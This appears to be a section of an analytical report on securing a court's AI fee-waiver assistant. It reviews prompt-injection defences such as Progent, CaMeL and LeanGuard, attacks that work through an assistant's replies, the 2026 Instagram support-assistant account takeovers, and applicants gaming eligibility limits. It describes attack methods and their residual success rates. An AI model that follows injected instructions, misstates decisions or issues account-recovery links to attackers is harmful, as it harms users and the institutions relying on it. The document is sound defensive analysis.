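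In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) have a model read the user's request and write a list of permitted tool calls, such as sending a message to one named colleague. The model can propose changes to the list as the assistant learns more, and a solver checks whether each change only removes permissions. If it does, the software applies the change automatically. Otherwise, the software asks for approval. An attacker who fools the model therefore cannot add a permission unless somebody approves it.

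Progent cut attack success from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on another benchmark. In these tests the researchers automatically approved every request for more permissions, to simulate a careless user, so the reductions did not depend on human review. When a person reviewed the permissions on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

Even a perfect guarantee about permissions does not guarantee that the assistant follows a company's policy. Permission to cancel flights, for example, does not ensure that a particular customer's ticket is refundable. When Sankar and colleagues ran Progent on τ²-bench, a forbidden action took effect in 2.6 per cent of conversations, compared with 2.0 per cent without any guard, a difference that could be due to chance. With LeanGuard, the rate was zero, but LeanGuard's own rules defined which actions were forbidden.

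CaMeL protects the assistant's plan from the material it reads. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, one model receives only the user's request and writes the plan. A second model reads untrusted documents but cannot use tools. A program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the security rules before each tool call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that the plan is a Python program and that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than several simpler defences, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks.

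CaMeL would help protect the court's assistant against instructions hidden in a bank statement, because the model that reads the statement could not change the plan. That model could still be tricked into reporting savings of 2,900. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, which makes sense for a personal assistant working for that user. But the court's assistant works for the court, and its user may be the attacker. The court should therefore write the plan itself, as it does with a fixed question flow.

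Checks on single actions can also miss a violation that builds up over several steps, as *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes. For example, if a shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above 50 dollars, an assistant could make three refunds of 40 dollars without it. LeanGuard can check earlier actions, but only if someone writes a rule that requires it. When Sankar and colleagues had a language model look for policy breaches that LeanGuard had allowed, one gap it found was a missing limit on the total mobile data a customer could add.

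A guardrail also cannot make an assistant act when it should. *PolicyGuide* (2026) points out that these checks start only when the assistant proposes an action. If the court's assistant wrongly tells a qualifying applicant that she has no chance, it may never propose the waiver, and there will be nothing to check. A rules engine avoids this problem because it works out the result for every applicant who completes the questions.

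### Harm in the reply itself

An assistant can also do harm just by what it writes. Sankar and colleagues looked separately at customer-service and travel attacks whose success depended only on the text of the reply. These succeeded in 41.0 per cent of conversations without LeanGuard and 30.2 per cent with it. Across all seven domains, 289 attacks succeeded despite LeanGuard. It allowed no changes to records in those conversations, and in 158 of them it allowed no tool calls.

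In the customer-service conversations, assistants misstated company policy or wrote abusive messages. Travel assistants asked customers for unnecessary passport or card details. In the medical domain, attackers got assistants to ignore a patient's allergy or give a manipulated diagnosis. FORGE is also limited against attacks that work through the assistant's text. Once Palumbo and colleagues stopped counting attacks whose tool calls FORGE had blocked, 0.2 per cent of attacks on AgentDojo still succeeded, all through the final reply. Shi and colleagues likewise say Progent does not address attacks that affect only the assistant's text.

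For a public body, a false reply can be as damaging as a false record. If hidden text in a document made the assistant tell Mara that the court had refused her waiver, she might give up her claim even though the record was correct. A company may also be held responsible for what its assistant tells people. Hong and colleagues cite Air Canada, which had to pay a customer its chatbot had misled.

Off-purpose use also works through the reply. An assistant can write an essay for Mara's son without calling a tool, so a guardrail on actions cannot stop it. Of the four aims of manipulation, symbolic guardrails are therefore most useful against persuasion and hidden instructions that aim at an action.

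Hong and colleagues suggest response templates for some of these cases. A template is a message that a person writes in advance, with gaps that a program fills from the record. After the engine decides Mara's case, the program could show her this:

> The court has refused a fee waiver for claim 4711. Your savings of 3,200 are above the limit of 3,000, and a clerk has decided that your circumstances do not amount to exceptional hardship. You can ask a judge to review this decision.

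Nobody can talk the model into changing this message, because the model does not write it. The program should fill the gaps only with numbers, dates and items from fixed lists. If it inserted text an applicant typed, someone could use the court's letters to deliver a fraudulent message, as De Ceukelaire did with companies' chat transcripts.

Templates protect only the messages that use them. If the model can also chat freely alongside the official result, it can still contradict the result, invent a deadline or write an essay. The court could show decisions on a separate page and label the chat as unofficial help, but some applicants would probably believe the chat anyway. If the court uses templates for every reply, the model can no longer do any of these things, but the assistant becomes a fixed question flow again. None of these studies measured how much templates reduce the 30.2 per cent,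 or how many honest users they would leave without help.

A reasonable compromise is to use templates for decisions, deadlines, payments and requests for personal information, and to let the model explain ordinary terms such as "income". An attacker could still get the assistant to give a misleading explanation or do their homework, but not to produce an official-looking decision.

### How closely company policies resemble statutes

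Most of this evidence comes from shops, airlines and phone companies. Their policies partly resemble the court's fee waiver rule, since both combine conditions and alternatives. For example, a ticket may be refundable if the customer bought insurance or the airline cancelled the flight. Both kinds of rule also use amounts, dates and categories, which code can check equally well for either.

But company policies are usually much smaller. LeanGuard's three τ²-bench policies contain 45 rules in total, while the British Nationality Act needed about 500. A company can also rewrite a policy that is hard to check and decide what its own words mean, while the court can do neither with a statute. The common-sense requirements that Hong and colleagues could not enforce are the closest match to "exceptional hardship", so their figure of 74 per cent does not show how much of a typical statute could be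 enforced in code.

Baracaldo makes the related point in *From Alignment to Access Control* that some company policies need a firm guarantee, while fixed rules cannot enforce others at all. The fee-waiver rule combines both kinds. Code can guarantee that people get a waiver only if they pass the income and savings tests or a clerk accepts their hardship claim, but it cannot guarantee that the clerk judges the claim correctly.

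The biggest difference between these businesses and the court is that the businesses already hold the records that settle most cases, which is partly why guardrails work well for them. An airline's records show who bought a ticket and whether the plane has left, and a shop's show whether it delivered the lamp. The court does not know how much Mara has in the bank, so without an outside record its guardrail can check only the number she typed.

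## False answers and checks against records

A fixed form is no better than a chatbot at detecting invented facts like those CRAFT used to win some of its airline cases. To stop Mara from falsely entering 2,900 in the savings field, the court needs another source of information about her savings, or she needs a reason to tell the truth.

### Lying, shading and trying again

Entering 2,900 when she knows the balance is 3,200 is a plain lie, and a bank record would expose it.

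A shaded answer is harder to catch than an outright lie. Suppose Mara has 3,200 in the bank but owes the nursing home 700 on Friday. She enters 2,500, perhaps sincerely believing that money she is about to hand over no longer counts as savings. The bank record would show 3,200, but she doesn't dispute the balance; she and the court disagree about what "savings" means. A better question would help more than a record, such as one asking for the total in all her accounts today, before subtracting any unpaid bills. "Exceptional hardship" can't be reworded this way.

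An applicant can also rerun the questionnaire until it gives the result she wants. Mara enters 3,200, sees a refusal, goes back and tries a lower figure. Rechecking the rules each time, as docassemble does, doesn't help here, because the program can't tell a correction from a guess. Hiding the limit would not stop her either. If she knows only that it lies somewhere between 0 and 10,000, she can try the middle of the range, discard the wrong half and repeat. To find the limit to within 10, she needs about

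$$\log_2 \frac{10{,}000}{10} \approx 9.97$$

attempts, so ten will do.

*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) found similar behaviour among loan officers at a large European bank. The bank's software rated each loan applicant from 1 (best) to 24 using recorded facts alone, and rejected anyone whose rating was worse than a cut-off. Loan officers could not overrule it, but they could change the recorded facts and request a new rating, and they earned a bonus that depended on how much they lent. They requested 442,255 ratings for 242,011 applications. The number of retries jumped for applications rated just worse than the cut-off, and when the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 in January 2009, the jump moved with it.

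In one case, a loan officer entered debts of 23,000 euros and got a rating of 12, when approval required an 11. The officer lowered the debts to 10,000, added 50 to the monthly income, and got the 11. The officer then tried debts of 19,000, failed again, went back to 10,000 and booked the loan.

Many retries must have been honest corrections, but loans with more retries in their applications defaulted more often. After allowing for differences between loans, customers and officers, Berg and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in the number of ratings went with a default rate 10 to 15 per cent higher. Officers who made their changes quickly also had worse loans. The bank checked the paperwork for a random sample of loans, but this evidently did not deter everyone. Loan officers get far more practice than someone who applies for one fee waiver, so the court should expect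 some attempts, though clumsier ones.

### What tax returns show about unchecked figures

Tax offices have long asked the public fixed questions and applied exact rules to the answers. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with the Danish tax authority on a representative sample of more than 40,000 people. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The researchers then compared what people had declared with what the auditors found.

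People concealed about 0.3 per cent of the income that an employer, bank or other third party had also reported, and roughly 40 per cent of the income that only they reported. Evasion was still low overall, because third parties report most Danish income. The following year, letters threatening an audit made people declare more of their self-reported income and had no effect on the rest. The 40 per cent is probably an underestimate, since auditors can miss untraceable cash.

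The same form, with the same penalties, produced nearly perfect answers to some questions and very poor answers to others. For the fee waiver, a salary is like the income people reported accurately, if the court can see what the employer reported. Savings, cash earnings and the cost of a parent's care are like the income people reported badly, until the court finds somebody else who knows the figure.

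In American tax data, false income figures cluster where they bring the largest credit. The Earned Income Tax Credit pays low-income workers more as their earnings rise, until it reaches a maximum. Saez (2010) found in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* that reported incomes clustered around the point where the credit first reaches that maximum, but only among the self-employed and not among employees, whose employers report their wages. Someone who earned less than that amount would gain by claiming *more* income than they had, so a tax office that looked only for hidden earnings would miss the lie.

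The pile-up is not necessarily evidence of lying, because self-employed people can also choose how much to work. Kuka (2014), in *EITC and the Self-employed*, tested this by comparing two sets of data in which people had different reasons to misreport their income, and concluded that most of the pile-up came from breaking the rules. Audit data support this conclusion, according to Chetty, Friedman and Saez (2012), in *Using Differences in Knowledge Across Neighborhoods*. Economists have since challenged Saez's use of the pile-up's size to estimate how strongly people respond to tax rates. They argue that the estimate depends on guessing what incomes would have looked like without the credit. This is a serious problem for the estimate, but it does not cast doubt on the existence of the pile-up.

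### What a published limit reveals

Misreporting of this kind depends on knowing the rule. Chetty and colleagues found that in Chicago in 2008, 6.5 per cent of people claiming the credit were self-employed and reported exactly the income that maximised their refund, compared with 0.6 per cent in Rapid City, South Dakota. Nationally, the practice almost tripled between 1996 and 2009. People who moved to an area where it was common began to report incomes that brought larger refunds, and people who moved away from such an area continued to report them, as one would expect if they had learned the rule. The practice was also more common where there were more professional tax preparers. A chatbot that explains a savings limit to everyone who asks could spread this kind of knowledge faster.

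The fee waiver creates a sharper incentive to lie than the tax credit, which changes gradually. An applicant with savings of 2,999 pays nothing and one with 3,000 pays the whole fee, so understating savings by 1 can save an applicant as much as understating them by 1,000.

Colombia's experience is the closest to the court's problem. In the 1990s, the government began interviewing households about their homes, schooling and work, and a program turned the answers into a poverty score from 0 to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) studied the records of about 18 million people. After local officials learned the formula in 1997, a sharp break appeared in the scores at exactly 47. The study also found groups of families in the same town and month with almost identical answers, and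 97 per cent of those families scored below the limit.

In most cases, the recorded score matched the formula's correct result. People had mostly changed the answers rather than the calculation, so a correctly encoded rule gave insurance to the wrong families. Camacho and Conover mainly blame local politicians, but they accept that some households also lied.

A court could look for a similar break in its own applications, but a break can have more than one cause. Suppose 90 applicants report savings between 2,800 and 2,999, and only 30 report between 3,000 and 3,199. Some may have lied, or people just over the 3,000 limit may have seen no point in applying. Camacho and Conover addressed the equivalent doubt by checking household surveys, in which a low score brought no benefit, and found no break there. Even a break caused by lying does not show which applicants lied. And once applicants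 learn that the court watches figures just under 3,000, they can avoid suspicion by entering a much lower figure, such as 1,700.

The limit is law, so a court can't properly keep it secret, even if secrecy might seem safer. People can't claim a waiver they don't know about or challenge a refusal under a rule they haven't seen. Secrecy also gives power to those who know the rule. Before knowledge of the Colombian formula spread, many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and local politicians held more interviews around elections.

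People can also use knowledge of a limit honestly. Wage earners in neighbourhoods where people knew most about the tax credit received refunds 20 per cent larger on average than those in neighbourhoods where people knew least. Chetty and colleagues attribute this mainly to real changes in earnings, because employees have little scope to misreport wages. Mara could similarly pay the nursing home 250 early and truthfully report 2,950. If the legislature wants to prevent this, it can write a rule about recent payments.

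The court can publish the whole rule without revealing which applications it will check. It could even announce that it checks one in ten at random, since no applicant would know whether hers would be checked.

### The attack on Meta's support assistant

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by giving a support assistant email addresses that did not belong to the account holders. Meta, Instagram's owner, had announced in March that its AI support could reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first report of the attacks. An attacker asked for help with somebody else's account and supplied a new address. The assistant sent a recovery link to that address, and the attacker used it to set a new password. The stolen accounts included that of the cosmetics retailer Sephora and the dormant account of the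 Obama White House.

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected by the breach, which began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May. According to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts*, Meta treats that number as an upper bound because some of the requests may have come from the real owners. The larger figure in some reports, about 34,000 affected accounts, comes from internal Meta documents described in Isaac and Tan's *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026). According to these documents, attackers got into 20,000 of those accounts and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. The two totals therefore seem to measure different things. Isaac and Tan do not say what happened to the other 14,000 accounts, but unused recovery links would explain them.

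In its breach notice, quoted in this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, Meta maintains that the support tool "functioned as intended" and that, because of a bug in separate code, the system never checked whether the address belonged to the account. The security experts in Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* instead classed the attack as prompt injection, saying that attackers had persuaded the chatbot to reset passwords. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher, told Krebs on Security (2026) that chatbots, like human support staff, are eager to help and can be tricked.

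Meta has an interest in clearing its AI product, but its account fits the evidence fairly well. The attackers made a plain request and seem not to have needed elaborate persuasion. If Meta is right, a web form that used the same code would have sent out the same links, and fixed questions would not have protected anyone.

Under either account, the same missing check would have stopped the attack in the form it took. Ordinary code should compare the address with those already on file for the account before sending a link, and refuse if none matches. In Meta's version, the bug skipped this comparison. In the experts' version, an attacker could have persuaded the model to request a link but could not have changed the result of the comparison. LeanGuard similarly relies on trusted records, whatever the conversation contains. Meta has promised to fix this check before it relaunches the tool, according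 to TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026).

The fix would fail many people who need account recovery because they have lost the address on file. In a letter from US attorneys general to Meta, published by their national association, NAAG (2024), one user complained that a hacker had replaced the email address on the account and removed the phone number. Under the comparison, that user would be refused and the hacker would receive the link. Meta also credits its automated support with a 30 per cent rise last year in the number of American and Canadian users who recovered hacked accounts, so switching it off would hurt people too.

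Such users need a second way to prove who they are, such as an address that the account had before the change. Extra login checks, set up in advance, would also have helped. The attackers said their method failed on accounts that required a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone.

### What the remedies cost honest applicants

Checking answers against records is the remedy with the best evidence, given the Danish results. Colombia eventually adopted this approach, and Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital rights group, describes a system that compares people's answers with 34 public and private databases. To check fee waiver applications, the court would need legal access to tax and bank records, which many applicants would reasonably find intrusive. It could limit the intrusion by checking only the applications it is about to approve, since applicants have little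 reason to give false answers that lead to a refusal.

Records also contain mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 50 of them understate their savings. A lookup catches 45 of the 50, but it also flags 19 honest applicants, perhaps because it counts a joint account that holds a sister's money. Of the 64 people flagged, 30 per cent have told the truth. Robodebt showed the harm that can follow when an agency treats a mismatch as proof. When a record and an answer differ, the court should show the applicant the record and ask for an explanation, and she should not lose the waiver until somebody has read her reply.

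Identity checks would stop somebody from applying in Mara's name or reading her file, and they let the court find the right records, but they don't catch a false figure from Mara herself. They also shut out people with no phone or current identity card, so the court should offer another way to prove identity, such as a visit to the counter.

The court could ask for documents where it has no record to consult. An invoice from the nursing home is good evidence of Mara's bill, although forgers can alter a file and attackers can hide instructions in one. But someone who has fled a violent partner may have left her papers behind, and a cleaner paid in cash may never have had a payslip. If the form requires an upload, these applicants can't finish it, and nobody considers whether they qualify. The form therefore needs an "I don't have this" button that leads to a clerk.

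Dishonest applicants will press that button too. Suppose 100 people a year say they have no papers, 10 of them are lying, and the fee is 300. If the court accepts a signed declaration from all of them, it loses 3,000 in fees from the 10 liars. If it refuses them all, it collects at most 3,000 from the liars, and the 90 people who qualify can't bring their claims unless they find the money. For a small fee, accepting the declarations seems clearly better. A larger benefit would justify more checking, or a provisional grant that the agency confirms later.

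A declaration deters lying only if the court sometimes checks. Let *F* be the fee, *P* the penalty on top of the fee for a false declaration, and *q* the chance that the court discovers the lie. A purely calculating applicant gains by lying when

$$(1 - q)F > qP, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q < \frac{F}{F + P}$$

With a fee of 300 and a penalty of 1,200, the court has to catch at least one lie in five to make lying unprofitable. Doubling the penalty lowers this to one in nine, so the court can check fewer answers. But heavy penalties also frighten honest people who aren't sure whether an unpaid bill reduces their savings. The court should let people correct mistakes without punishment and keep the penalty for deliberate lies.

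Logs of changed answers are useful against reruns. At the bank that Berg and colleagues studied, the official systems kept only the last rating for each application, but a risk system that most loan officers didn't know about kept them all. The court could store every value an applicant enters, when she entered it, and whether she had already seen a result. A change from 3,200 to 320 before any result may be a typing error, but a change from 3,200 to 2,900 a minute after a refusal is worth asking about. It would also help to show the result only after the applicant has submitted and signed her answers, and then to let her correct them through a clerk.

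An anonymous eligibility checker undoes much of this. Mara could use it to find figures that work, then enter them once in the real application, where the log would show only a single answer. But removing the checker would deprive everyone else of a quick way to find out whether applying is worthwhile, so the court should probably keep it and check the final figures against records.

A human reviewer can notice inconsistencies that these checks would miss, such as an applicant who reports no income but describes a daily commute. A reviewer can also accept a letter from a shelter in place of a bank statement. But in both Colombia and the European bank, the people who misreported the facts were largely those who collected or entered them. In Colombia, the break at 47 was larger in towns with closer mayoral elections, where an extra vote mattered more, and appeared to be smaller where more people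 read newspapers or belonged to community organisations. The system should therefore record any change to the stored figures by the clerks who hear from applicants without papers, and someone else should regularly recheck a sample of the waivers each clerk grants.
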